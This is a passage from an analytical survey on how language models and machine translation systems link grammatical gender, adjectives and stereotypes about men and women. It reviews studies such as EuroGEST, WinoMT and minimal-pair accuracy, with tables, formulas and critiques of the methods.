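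The table gives their results for the averaging method. The two percentages are for template sentences, and the last two columns compare the combined scores for templates and Wikipedia.

| Language | Model | Noun gap removed | Job-title gap kept | Combined, templates | Combined, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | BETO | 98.0% | 92.1% | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| Spanish | mBERT | 97.7% | 78.3% | 0.870 | 0.884 |
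| Spanish | XLM-R | 95.7% | 82.9% | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| French | CamemBERT | 98.9% | 78.4% | 0.875 | 0.837 |
| French | mBERT | 96.8% | 76.7% | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| French | XLM-R | 98.0% | 75.9% | 0.855 | 0.860 |

Template sentences removed slightly more of the noun gap than Wikipedia did in all six cases, but Wikipedia had the higher combined score in three. Xiao and Li still conclude that templates do better than every variant based on Wikipedia.

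They also found that averaging worked better than more sophisticated methods. Across all their settings, it removed 93 percent of the noun gap, compared with 77 percent for a support vector machine (which separates the two groups with a boundary) and 44 percent for linear discriminant analysis. They infer that grammatical gender in these models is a general shift between two groups of nouns.

But averaging is almost certain to do best in this comparison if, as seems likely, the gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. The method defines the grammatical direction as that same difference, so projecting it out makes the two averages equal. Xiao and Li tested the method on nouns that hadn't contributed to the averages, so the result shows that the shift is much the same for new nouns, but not that it consists only of grammar.

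The job titles are even harder to interpret, because nobody knows how much of their gap should remain once grammar is removed. *Actriz* is a feminine noun as well as a word for a woman, so even a method that removed grammar perfectly would narrow the gap between *actor* and *actriz*. Linear discriminant analysis kept the most of the job titles' gap on average (87 percent), but it also removed the least from the inanimate nouns.

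### What projection can't separate

Projection removes the average difference between feminine and masculine nouns, whatever its cause. If Spanish writers did describe things in more womanly terms when the nouns for them are feminine, projection would remove the effect of that habit along with the effect of *la* and *una*. The method therefore can't test whether grammatical gender affects descriptions.

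Removing the grammatical gender direction from word vectors also causes a problem with single words like *luna* ("moon"), which is feminine in Spanish poetry as well as in grammar. Any part of the poetic association that lies along that direction is removed with the grammar. The rest remains, but a researcher can't tell from the numbers whether it came from poetry or from some grammatical habit peculiar to that word.

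Xiao and Li tried to reduce the influence of such nouns by giving less weight to those strongly associated with men or women. This mostly made the noun results worse. For BETO with Wikipedia sentences, the share of the noun gap removed fell from 97 percent to about 83 percent. One reason may be that they identified these nouns using a man–woman direction that itself includes grammatical gender, so a noun could lose weight just for being clearly feminine in grammar.

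Bias that remains after the correction is also hard to detect. In English, researchers can check whether stereotypically female words still cluster together. Zhou and colleagues note that this check doesn't work in Spanish, where masculine and feminine words may each cluster for grammatical reasons alone.

### Stereotypes about people in 30 languages

A test can avoid much of this trouble if the grammatical gender in its sentences refers to a person. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) used such sentences to test 24 open language models in English and 29 other European languages. It started with 3,565 English sentences that other researchers had written to represent 16 stereotypes, seven about women and nine about men. The sentences are in the first person and don't reveal the speaker's gender, as in "I am emotional."

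A translation may have to reveal the speaker's gender. In Slovak, "I am emotional" is *Som emotívny* when a man says it and *Som emotívna* when a woman does. To collect minimal pairs like this in the 20 languages that can mark a speaker's gender, Rowe and colleagues put each sentence through Google Translate twice, once introduced by "The man said" and once by "The woman said". If the two translations differed by at most two letters in one word, they kept both. If the translations were identical, they kept the sentence as neutral and made a pair by adding "he said" and "she said", or "the man said" and "the woman said". They made pairs the same way in languages like Finnish, where such sentences never mark the speaker's gender.

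The result was 14,538 gendered pairs and 56,497 neutral sentences. Professional translators checked 100 sentences per language and agreed with 95.9 percent of the gender labels.

For each pair, the researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two versions. Let $\ell$ be the average log-probability of a version's tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. The score is then:

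$$r_{\text{masc}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_{\text{masc}}-\ell_{\text{fem}})}}$$

A score of 0.5 means no preference. If the averages are −2.0 for the masculine version and −2.1 for the feminine one, the score is about 0.52. (The published formula has the two terms in the opposite order, which contradicts the description around it and is presumably a slip.)

A score above 0.5 doesn't necessarily indicate a stereotype, because models often have a masculine default, meaning they tend to choose masculine forms when nothing in the text indicates gender. Rowe and colleagues estimated this default for each model and language by averaging scores across seven stereotypes about women and seven about men. If the default is 0.60 and sentences about being neat score 0.45, neatness is 0.15 closer to women than the default, even though 0.45 alone looks almost neutral.

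The models associated women most strongly with beauty, empathy and neatness, and men with strength, toughness, professionalism and leadership. Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently. The exceptions were the stereotypes that women are weak, that men are providers and that men are sexual. Models tended to associate the sentences about sex with women instead. Larger models within a family had stronger stereotypes, and training models to follow instructions didn't reliably weaken them.

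The association of women with beauty and men with strength resembles the contrast between elegant and sturdy bridges. But these sentences are about people, so they don't show that a model extends the contrast to things whose nouns are feminine or masculine.

### Whether EuroGEST confuses grammar with gender

Xiao and Li object that EuroGEST's labels equate grammatical gender with social gender. That would be a serious flaw if the benchmark treated *mesa* ("table") as a word about women. But in *Som emotívna* ("I am emotional"), the feminine ending agrees with the speaker, so it indicates that the speaker is a woman. The translators had to judge whether the grammar showed that a man or a woman was speaking.

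The results are also hard to explain by grammar. Sentences about female stereotypes had lower masculine scores than those about male stereotypes, whether the masculine and feminine versions differed in a word ending, in "he" and "she", or in "the man" and "the woman". The pattern appeared in Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish, which have no grammatical gender.

Grammar does interfere in smaller ways. In the published list of added phrases, the Russian and Ukrainian versions of "she said" have a masculine verb, like *skazal ona* instead of *skazala ona* in Russian. The error probably makes the feminine version less likely whatever the sentence is about, so subtracting the default should remove most of its effect. Rowe and colleagues also found pairs in which the changed ending marked the gender of the speaker's romantic partner, because Google Translate had translated a man's partner as a woman.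 These errors are reasons to distrust small differences between languages, but not the overall pattern.

Rowe and colleagues found that gender stereotypes in language models were largely alike across the official languages of the European Union. They ranked the stereotypes by how masculine they were in three models built mainly for European languages. In every language, most stereotypes about men ranked as more masculine than most of those about women. All three models shared a few exceptions. In Czech, they associated childishness more with women than with men, contrary to the stereotype. In Slovenian, they associated weakness with women, which they didn't do in most other languages.

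Some of this agreement may come from the study's design. The sentences in every language were translated from the same English set, so they could not reveal a stereotype peculiar to Greece or Latvia. Multilingual models also use many of the same internal features for different languages. The results show that a model's stereotypes are similar across European languages, but they are weaker evidence that the speakers' stereotypes are similar.

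### Physical descriptions

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* measured how closely a model's associations match people's, which EuroGEST doesn't do. It used 316 English descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", of which 170 came from language models, 50 from people describing pictures and 96 from novels. The researchers collected 14,706 ratings from 304 Americans, who judged on a seven-point scale how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person had the feature. Nobody rated the same feature for more than one gender, which discouraged direct comparisons between genders.

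People associated 53 percent of the descriptions significantly more with one gender than with the others. English adjectives don't change form to match the nouns they describe, so these associations must come from what the words mean and how people use them.

Descriptions rated high for women weren't always rated low for men. The correlation between the two ratings was only −0.16 overall, with −0.61 for the descriptions that people had written and +0.27 for those from novels. This is a problem for association scores, which subtract similarity to one gender from similarity to the other. A description that suits both men and women can get the same score as one that suits neither.

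The researchers asked 16 models the same questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average correlation with the human ratings across the three genders, at 0.67, and GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest, at 0.17. Models generally matched people less well on men than on women. People also used the extremes of the scale more often than models did, so a model's ratings may understate how gendered a description sounds to a reader. Some models declined to answer, mostly when asked about a non-binary person.

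### Abstract words

Models also associate words with men or women when the words don't describe people. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026), in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models*, calculated gender scores for about 103,000 English words and phrases in 12 models, ranging from word2vec to a recent OpenAI embedding model. They compared these scores with people's ratings of how concrete each term is, from 1 (most abstract) to 5 (most concrete).

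The more masculine a term was, the more abstract it tended to be in all 12 models, with an average correlation of −0.174. The most feminine tenth of terms had an average concreteness of 3.42, compared with 2.83 for the most masculine tenth. Among words for acts of communication, "crying" and "whisper" were concrete and feminine, while "justify" and "vindicate" were abstract and masculine. The correlation is weak and accounts for about 3 percent of the variation. For single words it was weaker still, at −0.085, and one model showed a slight reversal.

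The pattern also appeared in what models wrote. In an existing collection of word associations, three language models gave the first three words they associated with each of about 10,500 prompts, repeating the task 100 times. More abstract prompts led to more masculine responses, with average correlations between concreteness and masculinity of −0.22 for Llama 3, −0.18 for Claude 3.5 Haiku and −0.14 for Mistral, compared with −0.18 for people.

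Agreement can't have produced these associations in English, but a reader could easily mistake similar ones in Spanish for an effect of grammatical gender.

Guilbeault and Desikan repeated the test in nine other languages, using embeddings trained on each. The correlation was negative in all nine, though in Indonesian it was too close to zero to be meaningful. In the other eight, it ranged from −0.27 in Dutch to −0.04 in Portuguese. It also appeared in Persian (−0.19) and Estonian (−0.12), which have no grammatical gender.

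These figures depend heavily on the words chosen to represent men and women. The Dutch result used five pairs, but *man* and *vrouw* ("man" and "woman") alone gave +0.24, the opposite of the main finding. The Dutch words for "he" and "she" gave +0.37, because *zij* means both "she" and "they". Averaging over several pairs reduces the effect of such quirks, but there is still reason to doubt a single association score from an unfamiliar language.

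Guilbeault and Desikan didn't project out a grammatical direction, so their scores for Italian, French and Portuguese have the same problem as *mesa*. They suggest that grammatical gender might add noise, which would explain why the correlations in these languages were somewhat smaller. The effect may be more systematic. Many abstract nouns in these languages have feminine endings, including the words for "freedom" (*libertà*, *liberté* and *liberdade*). Grammar would pull such words towards women while their abstractness pulled them towards men. If so, projecting out the grammatical direction first should strengthen the correlations.

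## How adjectives change a person's gender in machine translation

Language models associate "beautiful" more with women and "strong" more with men. Such associations can change a person's gender in translation, because a sentence that doesn't specify gender in one language often has no gender-neutral equivalent in another.

### Why translation forces a choice

The English sentence "The surgeon is beautiful" can be translated into Spanish as *El cirujano es guapo* if the surgeon is a man or *La cirujana es guapa* if the surgeon is a woman. The article, noun and adjective all differ, and the English sentence doesn't indicate which forms to use. An English adjective can have even more counterparts when adjectives also change for number in the other language. Vanmassenhove (2019), in *On the Integration of Linguistic Features into Statistical and Neural Machine Translation*, gives the example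 of "smart", which matches four forms of the French *intelligent*.

A modern translation system reads the whole English sentence before producing the Spanish one piece by piece. It first has to choose between *El* and *La*, which largely determines the forms of the noun and adjective that follow. "Surgeon" probably favours *El*, since most surgeons in the training text are men. "Beautiful" probably favours *La*, and it can affect the choice even though it comes last in the English sentence. The surgeon's gender then depends on which association is stronger.

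The same problem arises when the source language has one pronoun for everyone. Hungarian *ő szép* means either "he is beautiful" or "she is beautiful". The only word besides the pronoun is the adjective, so it is the only clue a system has. *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Farkas and Németh, 2020) shows a screenshot from August 2020 in which Google Translate turned *ő szép* into "she is beautiful" and *ő erős* into "he is strong". Singular "they" would avoid the choice, but *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Prates, Avelar and Lamb, 2018) reports that the same service produced no neutral pronouns when translating Hungarian sentences about occupations.

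When a sentence doesn't indicate the surgeon's gender, neither the masculine nor the feminine translation is wrong. If writers use "beautiful" more often for women than for men, *La cirujana* is a sensible guess, though based on a stereotype. It is a mistranslation if the next sentence refers to the surgeon as "he".

### Short sentences with no clue to gender

Prates and colleagues ran an early test of adjectives as a side experiment in their study of occupations. They put 21 adjectives into sentences like *ő szép* ("he/she is beautiful") in languages with gender-neutral pronouns, including Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish, and translated them into English with Google Translate. For "shy", Google Translate used "she" in 36 percent of translations and "he" in 27 percent. For "guilty", it used "he" in 73 percent and never used "she".

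All the percentages are multiples of one eleventh, so each adjective apparently had only about 11 translations. "Shy" would then have had four translations with "she" and three with "he", and "guilty" eight with "he". With numbers this small, a contrast between two adjectives picked from 21 is weak evidence. Prates and colleagues also name "desirable" in their conclusion as an adjective that attracted female pronouns, but their figures imply one "she" and four "he". The clearer pattern is that "he" outnumbered "she" for 18 of the 21 adjectives.

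In December 2018, Google began to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation for some sentences. In its announcement, Google acknowledged that its translation service had favoured masculine forms for words like "strong" and feminine forms for words like "beautiful".

In April 2020, Farkas and Németh translated Hungarian sentences about 742 occupations into English, using a document function that still gave only one version of each sentence. They then added "good", "very good", "bad" or "very bad" before the occupation, as in *ő egy jó orvos*, "he/she is a good doctor". Adding "good" changed the English pronoun for 5 percent of occupations, and adding "very bad" changed it for 12 percent. They therefore conclude that the occupation affects the pronoun more than the adjective does.

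The percentages are low partly because few pronouns could change. Without an adjective, only 21 percent of the translations had "she", and almost every change was from "she" to "he". Adding "good" therefore removed about a quarter of the female pronouns, and adding "very bad" removed more than half.

A stereotype could explain why "bad" had more effect than "good". Konishi's participants treated "negative" as a masculine trait, and "guilty" and "cruel" mostly produced "he" in the earlier test. But "good" also made "he" more likely, which suggests that something besides the adjective's meaning was involved. Farkas and Németh suspect that longer sentences make the system more likely to use "he", but say this needs more research. Starting the sentence with a capital letter could also change the pronoun, so the system was sensitive to details unrelated to gender. Farkas and Németh didn't test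 adjectives with an obvious gender stereotype, so their figures don't show how "beautiful" would affect the pronoun used for a doctor.

### "Pretty" bakers and "grizzled" developers

*Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) combines two existing collections into WinoMT, a test of 3,888 English sentences that refer to people by their roles and use a pronoun to reveal one person's gender. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", the word "her" refers to the doctor, so a Spanish translation should have *la doctora*. The test is split about equally between men and women, and between roles that fit a gender stereotype and roles that contradict one.

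Stanovsky and colleagues tested six translation systems on eight target languages, and every system did better when a person's role fitted the gender stereotype. To score a system, software finds the translation of a word such as "doctor" and identifies its gender from its form. Its labels matched those of native speakers 87 percent of the time, while the speakers agreed with each other 90 percent of the time. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) later added Czech and Polish.

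Stanovsky and colleagues then put "pretty" before every woman's role and "handsome" before every man's. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 63.5 percent in Spanish, from 37.7 to 48.9 percent in Russian and from 38.4 to 42.9 percent in Ukrainian. In a sentence about a janitor who dislikes the baker "because she always messes up the kitchen", Google Translate used the masculine *el panadero* for the baker, though it translated "she" as *ella*. When the sentence said "the pretty baker", it used the feminine *la panadera bonita*.

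An adjective can also indicate a person's gender through its grammatical form. *Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* (2023) adapted WinoMT to Hindi-to-English translation, using 704 Hindi sentences in which the forms of adjectives, verbs and postpositions show whether a person is a man or a woman. A system that writes "she" because of a feminine ending has translated the Hindi correctly. The English adjective "pretty" has no such ending, so it can affect the translation only through its association with women.

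The English experiment used "pretty" only for women and "handsome" only for men, so it couldn't show whether the stereotypes mattered or whether any adjective would have helped. Troles and Schmid (2021), in *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, used association scores to choose ten feminine adjectives, such as "sassy" and "lovely", and ten masculine ones, such as "grizzled" and "eminent". They added each kind to sentences about both men and women, then translated the sentences into German with three commercial systems in July 2020.

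Their published counts give the following percentages of people with the correct gender, leaving out neutral and failed translations:

| System | Person | No adjective | Masculine adjective | Feminine adjective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | Woman | 78.2 | 84.0 | 89.6 |
| DeepL | Man | 93.7 | 93.3 | 88.8 |
| Microsoft | Woman | 64.6 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| Microsoft | Man | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.9 |
| Google | Woman | 55.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
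| Google | Man | 88.9 | 89.3 | 87.9 |

Even a stereotypically masculine adjective made the systems more likely to translate a woman's job title with a feminine noun. They were more likely to translate a female developer as *die Entwicklerin* if the English called her "grizzled" than if it didn't describe her. Troles and Schmid point out that Stanovsky and colleagues could probably have added either of their adjectives to every sentence and still raised the accuracy. Much of the original gain may therefore have had nothing to do with stereotypes.

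But stereotypes did have some effect. The systems translated more women correctly when the adjective was stereotypically feminine than when it was stereotypically masculine, and DeepL also mistranslated more men as women. Across all sentences, replacing a masculine adjective with a feminine one raised the share of feminine translations by 4.9 percentage points for DeepL, 3.2 for Microsoft and 2.2 for Google.

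DeepL's figure is the most reliable of the three. With masculine adjectives, 19 percent of Microsoft's translations and 14 percent of Google's were wrong or impossible to classify, compared with about 4 percent for each with feminine adjectives. If the systems failed more often on some occupations than on others, the remaining masculine and feminine sentences aren't quite comparable. The feminine list also included "blonde" and "brunette", which may exaggerate the effect of stereotypes because their spelling nearly states the person's gender (the masculine forms are "blond" and "brunet").

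Nobody has explained why an adjective of either kind helped women in German, when "good" and "bad" had the opposite effect in translations from Hungarian. One difference is that the English sentences contained a pronoun that revealed the person's gender and the Hungarian ones didn't. An adjective might help a system connect the pronoun to the right person, but the two experiments also used different languages and adjectives.

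Troles and Schmid also tested verbs, using sentences with no pronoun to reveal the person's gender, such as "The X dances in the club" and "The X boasts about the new car", where X is an occupation. DeepL produced feminine translations for 11.9 percent of sentences with feminine verbs and 6.6 percent of those with masculine verbs. Microsoft's figures were 7.5 and 5.2 percent, and Google's difference was not significant. Occupation mattered far more than the verb. Unless the occupation was associated with women, fewer than 2 percent of translations were feminine, whatever the verb.

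*Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2022) extended the evidence to 20 target languages and to open models. Its sentences make the person's gender unambiguous, as in "My nurse is a good father." The models were more accurate when an adjective's stereotype matched the person's gender. For example, they did better on "The nanny is my sexy sister" than on "The nanny is my logical sister". It made no difference whether the adjective described the occupation or the relative.

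The pattern had exceptions. In sentences about women, the five adjectives that resulted in the highest accuracy were all stereotypically feminine, but "dainty" and "emotional" resulted in lower accuracy than "tough". A translation model doesn't necessarily associate "emotional" strongly with women, even though people may consider it a feminine trait.

### Descriptions in dialogue

In a novel, clues to a speaker's gender may appear in the narration around the dialogue. In *WMT24 Test Suite*, Dawkins, Nejadgholi and Lo (2024) tested whether systems use stereotypes from the narration when they translate a character's words into Spanish, Czech and Icelandic. WMT is an annual conference with a competition for translation systems, and the 2024 entries included general language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

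The simplest sentences had the form "I think I'm courageous," I said. The Czech for "courageous" is *statečný* for a male speaker and *statečná* for a female speaker, but the English sentence doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. Dawkins and colleagues varied the adjective and sometimes added an adverb associated with men or women, such as "suavely" or "gently". One Czech system used masculine adjectives 62 percent of the time after masculine adverbs and 5 percent of the time after feminine ones.

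To separate the influence of the adjective from that of the adverb, they used logistic regression. This method gives each feature of a sentence a weight, adds the weights to a starting value to get a total $x$, and converts the total into the probability of a feminine ending:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

When Command R+ translated into Spanish, a positive adjective about character with no gender stereotype and no adverb had a 33 percent chance of a feminine ending, which corresponds to a starting value of −0.71. A feminine stereotype adds 0.50 to that value and raises the chance to 45 percent. A masculine stereotype subtracts 0.82 and lowers the chance to 18 percent.

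Dawkins and colleagues analysed three systems in each of three languages. In all nine cases, adjectives with a feminine stereotype were significantly more likely than neutral adjectives to have feminine endings. This is the most direct evidence that an adjective's stereotype affects a person's gender in translation, because the analysis takes account of whether the adjective is positive or negative and whether it concerns appearance or character. But the researchers chose these systems because adverbs had affected them most, so a typical system may be less sensitive to stereotypes.

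A second set of passages introduced two characters with descriptions such as "the pretty nurse" and "the strong doctor". When the English didn't specify their genders, Claude 3.5 never used feminine Spanish adjectives for characters with masculine descriptions, but used them 39 percent of the time for those with feminine descriptions. For GPT-4, the figures were 0 and 27 percent.

Every description paired a stereotyped adjective with a matching occupation, so these large differences don't show the effect of "pretty" alone. The nurse might have been translated as a woman even without that adjective. The regressions can isolate only the effect of the adjective inside the quotation marks, which had little influence in these passages. A stereotypically feminine adjective there made feminine endings significantly more likely in three of nine cases, and it made them less likely with Claude 3.5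 in Icelandic.

Whether an adjective was positive or negative also affected its gender in translation, but the effect differed between languages. In Spanish and Czech, five of the six systems analysed were more likely to make negative adjectives masculine. In Icelandic, all three systems were more likely to make them feminine. An association between bad qualities and men therefore can't explain the results in every language.

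Some systems translate a character with the stereotypical gender even when the text states a different one. In one passage, a "chaste secretary" speaks and the narration continues with "he said", which shows that the secretary is a man. GPT-4's accuracy in Spanish was 99 percent when the character's gender fitted the description and 53 percent when it didn't. Claude 3.5 fell from 100 to 74 percent and Command R+ only from 100 to 95, while three anonymous online systems showed almost no difference.

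The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 and may make fewer mistakes of this kind. But if a text describes a surgeon only as "beautiful", the surgeon's gender remains ambiguous, and even a better model has to guess, offer both versions or find a neutral wording. Greater ability doesn't necessarily weaken the associations behind the guess, since Rowe and colleagues found stronger stereotypes in the larger models of a family.

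### The adjectives a system chooses for objects

In all these experiments, the English or Hungarian text supplies an adjective, and the researchers look at the gender of the person in the translation. The claim about bridges concerns the opposite effect, that a noun's gender affects which adjective the system uses. *Puente* ("bridge") is always masculine in Spanish, so the system has no gender to choose.

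A translator could render the English phrase "a handsome bridge" with a word for "beautiful" or "imposing" in both Spanish (*hermoso* or *imponente*) and German (*schön* or *stattlich*). If grammatical gender influenced the choice, "imposing" should be more common in Spanish, where the word for "bridge" is masculine, and "beautiful" more common in German, where it is feminine.

None of these studies tested which of two adjectives a system would choose for an object. They all recorded the gender of pronouns, nouns or adjective endings that referred to people.

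The evidence that adjectives change a person's gender in translation doesn't make it much more likely that grammatical gender changes how a system describes objects. To translate "beautiful surgeon" as a woman, a system only needs to associate "beautiful" with women, which it can learn from ordinary descriptions of people. For German grammar to make a system more likely to call a bridge beautiful, the system would also have to associate *Brücke* ("bridge") somewhat with women because the noun is feminine.

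The invented noun *calube* would also work in a test of translation from Spanish into English. Researchers could give a system two passages about this imaginary tool that differ only in grammatical gender, with *el calube es hermoso* in one and *la calube es hermosa* in the other. The English adjective should be the same in both. If the system wrote "handsome" for *el calube* and "beautiful" for *la calube* across many such pairs, grammatical gender would have changed how it described an object. The rest of each passage would have to make clear that a calube is a tool, because a system that took it for a person could choose the same two words to describe a man and a woman.

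## Whether a translation system uses context or a default gender

Pronouns usually specify a person's gender, which adjectives like "pretty" only suggest. If an English sentence refers to a librarian as "she", an Italian translation should use the feminine word for "librarian", regardless of which gender the system associates with the job. But a system may produce the feminine word without using the pronoun, because it translates every librarian as a woman.

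### Three measures

*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of sentences from the WinoMT test to find out whether a translation system uses context or a default gender. One sentence is "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books." The other has "he" instead of "she", which makes the two a minimal pair. The Italian should have *la bibliotecaria* for "she" and *il bibliotecario* for "he".

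The usual measure, gender accuracy, is the share of sentences in which the job title has the right gender. Minimal-pair accuracy, which Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, introduced, is the share of pairs in which both versions are right. For $N$ pairs, let $s_i$ be 1 if the "she" version of pair $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $h_i$ be the same for the "he" version:

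$$\text{gender accuracy}=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i+h_i)$$

$$\text{minimal-pair accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i h_i$$

A system that always writes *la bibliotecaria* gets one of the two librarian sentences right, so its gender accuracy is 50 percent and its minimal-pair accuracy is zero. Another system gets both librarian sentences right but translates every mechanic as the masculine *il meccanico*, so over the two pairs its gender accuracy is 75 percent and its minimal-pair accuracy is 50 percent.

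The third measure, prior bias, is the share of job titles that a system translates as masculine when the text doesn't give a gender. For example, the librarian sentence becomes "because they know a lot about books", so either Italian form is acceptable. The measure excludes job titles whose gender the scoring software can't identify.

All three measures cover only the person the pronoun refers to. In 2025, Manna and colleagues tested three systems, and all of them got the librarian's gender right in both versions. But one, OPUS-MT, began its translation *L'analista si è consultato*, with a masculine participle that makes the analyst a man. The English doesn't indicate the analyst's gender, but this mistake doesn't affect the score.

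### Results for small models

Manna and colleagues compared three related models with seven billion parameters each. Llama 2 is a general-purpose model from Meta. TowerBase is Llama 2 after more training on multilingual text and translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, in this case training on translation-related requests paired with good answers. Comparing the three shows what each stage of training adds.

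They also included their earlier results for OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART. These models have an older design, in which one part of the network processes the English sentence and another produces the Italian one.

The table gives the results in percent. The columns for women and men show gender accuracy on the full WinoMT test. The other columns cover 1,584 minimal pairs, half about jobs that mostly women do and half about jobs that mostly men do. The last two columns are calculated from the published breakdown of the correct pairs.

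| Model | Women | Men | Both versions right | Both right, women's jobs | Both right, men's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.3 | 80.8 | 13.1 | 19 | 7 |
| TowerBase | 22.6 | 78.4 | 12.3 | 19 | 6 |
| TowerInstruct | 52.0 | 72.9 | 36.7 | 37 | 36 |
| OPUS-MT | 20.6 | 70.1 | 6.1 | 10 | 2 |
| NLLB-200 | 41.8 | 79.6 | 30.2 | 42 | 19 |
| mBART | 46.5 | 83.2 | 38.5 | 48 | 29 |

Even the best of these results is poor. mBART got both versions right 38.5 percent of the time, while choosing a gender at random for each sentence would get both right 25 percent of the time. Llama 2, TowerBase and OPUS-MT did worse than random because they usually gave a job the same gender in both versions. Llama 2 and TowerBase never used the feminine *la meccanica* for a female mechanic.

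TowerInstruct is about as good as mBART overall, but it does equally well on jobs associated with women and with men, while mBART does much better on those associated with women. A larger and newer model is therefore not necessarily better at using a pronoun. The smallest version of NLLB-200, which Manna and colleagues used, has 600 million parameters but got more than twice as many pairs right as Llama 2.

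The claim about bridges mostly requires a translation system to override its source text. Small models do this with jobs when they translate a mechanic called "she" as a man. But models learn a strong association between mechanics and men from text, and they have to choose some gender for the Italian noun. Any association between *puente* ("bridge") and men is much weaker, and the model would have to replace an adjective that already had a good translation.

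### The gain for women and the loss for men

TowerInstruct was 29 percentage points more accurate than Llama 2 for women and 8 points less accurate for men. Accuracy for women rose most in jobs associated with men, from 9.9 to 40.9 percent. Accuracy for men fell most in jobs associated with women, from 70.2 to 58.4 percent, and fell by less than 4 points in jobs associated with men.

TowerInstruct must be making better use of the pronoun, because using feminine forms more often regardless of the pronoun wouldn't triple the share of pairs with both versions right. It would only raise accuracy for women and lower it for men. The drop in accuracy for men suggests that the model also uses feminine forms more often, and so translates some male nurses and housekeepers as women.

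Part of the loss may come from the scoring, because WinoMT counts a job title as wrong if its software can't identify the gender. This happened in 9.4 percent of Llama 2's translations and 12.8 percent of TowerInstruct's.

The test with "they" confirms that the default changed. Llama 2 used masculine forms for 85.3 percent of the people, TowerBase for 85.6 percent and TowerInstruct for 75.2 percent. Since about half the jobs are associated with women, a system that followed only stereotypes would use masculine forms about half the time. To reach 85 percent, Llama 2 must have used them for at least about 70 percent of the jobs associated with women, so its masculine default is stronger than its stereotypes.

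### Attention to the pronoun

Manna and colleagues also examined the models' attention weights, which control how much a model draws on each earlier word when it writes a new one. Each model has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, and every head has its own set of weights.

The researchers measured how much weight each head gave to "she" while the model wrote the Italian job title and its article. In the fifteenth layer, one head's average weight was 0.11 in Llama 2, 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Another head's average was 0.12 in Llama 2 and 0.16 in both Tower models. When the models wrote the other person's title, these heads never gave "she" a weight above 0.04, so they seem to connect the pronoun with the right person.

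Most of the increase came with TowerBase, which was no better than Llama 2 at choosing the correct gender. Manna and colleagues infer that training on translations taught the model to find the pronoun, but that only instruction tuning taught it to use the pronoun to choose the gender.

That is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The researchers measured attention only in pairs that the model translated correctly, 195 per model, so the results don't cover cases where a model gets the gender wrong. They also acknowledge that a high attention weight doesn't prove that the pronoun affected the output. A more direct test would be to switch off the two attention heads and check whether the model then translates female librarians as male.

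All the models attended less to "he" than to "she". A masculine default would explain the difference, because a model would then need the pronoun only when the person is a woman.

### Larger models

Llama 2 dates from 2023, and all six systems are far smaller than the leading models of 2026, for which there seem to be no published figures on minimal-pair accuracy. Manna and colleagues give two translations that ChatGPT produced in September 2025, in which a housekeeper called "he" became the feminine *la governante* and a farmer called "she" became the masculine *il contadino*. The housekeeper is a difficult case, because *il governante* means "ruler" and the translator would need a different word. The farmer is a clear mistake, since Italian has *la contadina*. Two examples don't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes.

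Murillo and colleagues provide better evidence about the default gender of large models. They translated WinoMT into Basque, in which the versions with "he" and "she" become the same sentence, leaving 1,827 sentences that don't reveal anyone's gender. This is a cleaner test than replacing "he" with "they", which a system might take to mean both the analyst and the librarian.

Fifteen systems translated the sentences into Spanish, and 14 of them also translated the sentences into French. All of the systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, favoured masculine forms.

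They then compared the translations with employment figures for the Basque Country from July 2025. A positive correlation means that a system used feminine forms more often for jobs with more women. In Spanish, GPT-5 had the highest correlation, at 0.49, followed by Google Translate at 0.39, DeepSeek-V3.2 at 0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.19. In French, a larger version of NLLB-200 had 0.43 and GPT-5 had 0.42. A system with a strong masculine default can still have a positive correlation, because it can use feminine forms more often for nurses than for mechanics and still use masculine forms for most nurses.

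For each job, they divided the share of masculine translations by the share of men in the job and subtracted 1, so zero means the two shares are equal. Housekeepers had the highest score in Spanish, at 23.4 on average. Only 3.5 percent of Basque housekeepers are men, so the score implies that about 85 percent of the translations were masculine ($24.4\times3.5$). Tailors scored only 12.4, but 7.3 percent of them are men, which implies that about 98 percent of the translations were masculine. Housekeepers therefore have the highest score mainly because so few of them are men.

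Gender mattered much less when Murillo and colleagues translated into Basque, where a system rarely has to choose a gender. They made masculine and feminine versions of 363 Spanish and 155 English sentences and compared the quality of the translations. Five of the 60 comparisons were significant at the 5 percent level, and chance alone would produce about three. Some of these five favoured the feminine versions.

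### Ordinary sentences and harder ones

WinoMT sentences are artificial, and half deliberately contradict a stereotype. Rescigno and colleagues instead used English sentences from a collection of real talks. A linguist marked the gender of each person in the English sentences and the gendered words in Italian translations by TowerInstruct and mBART.

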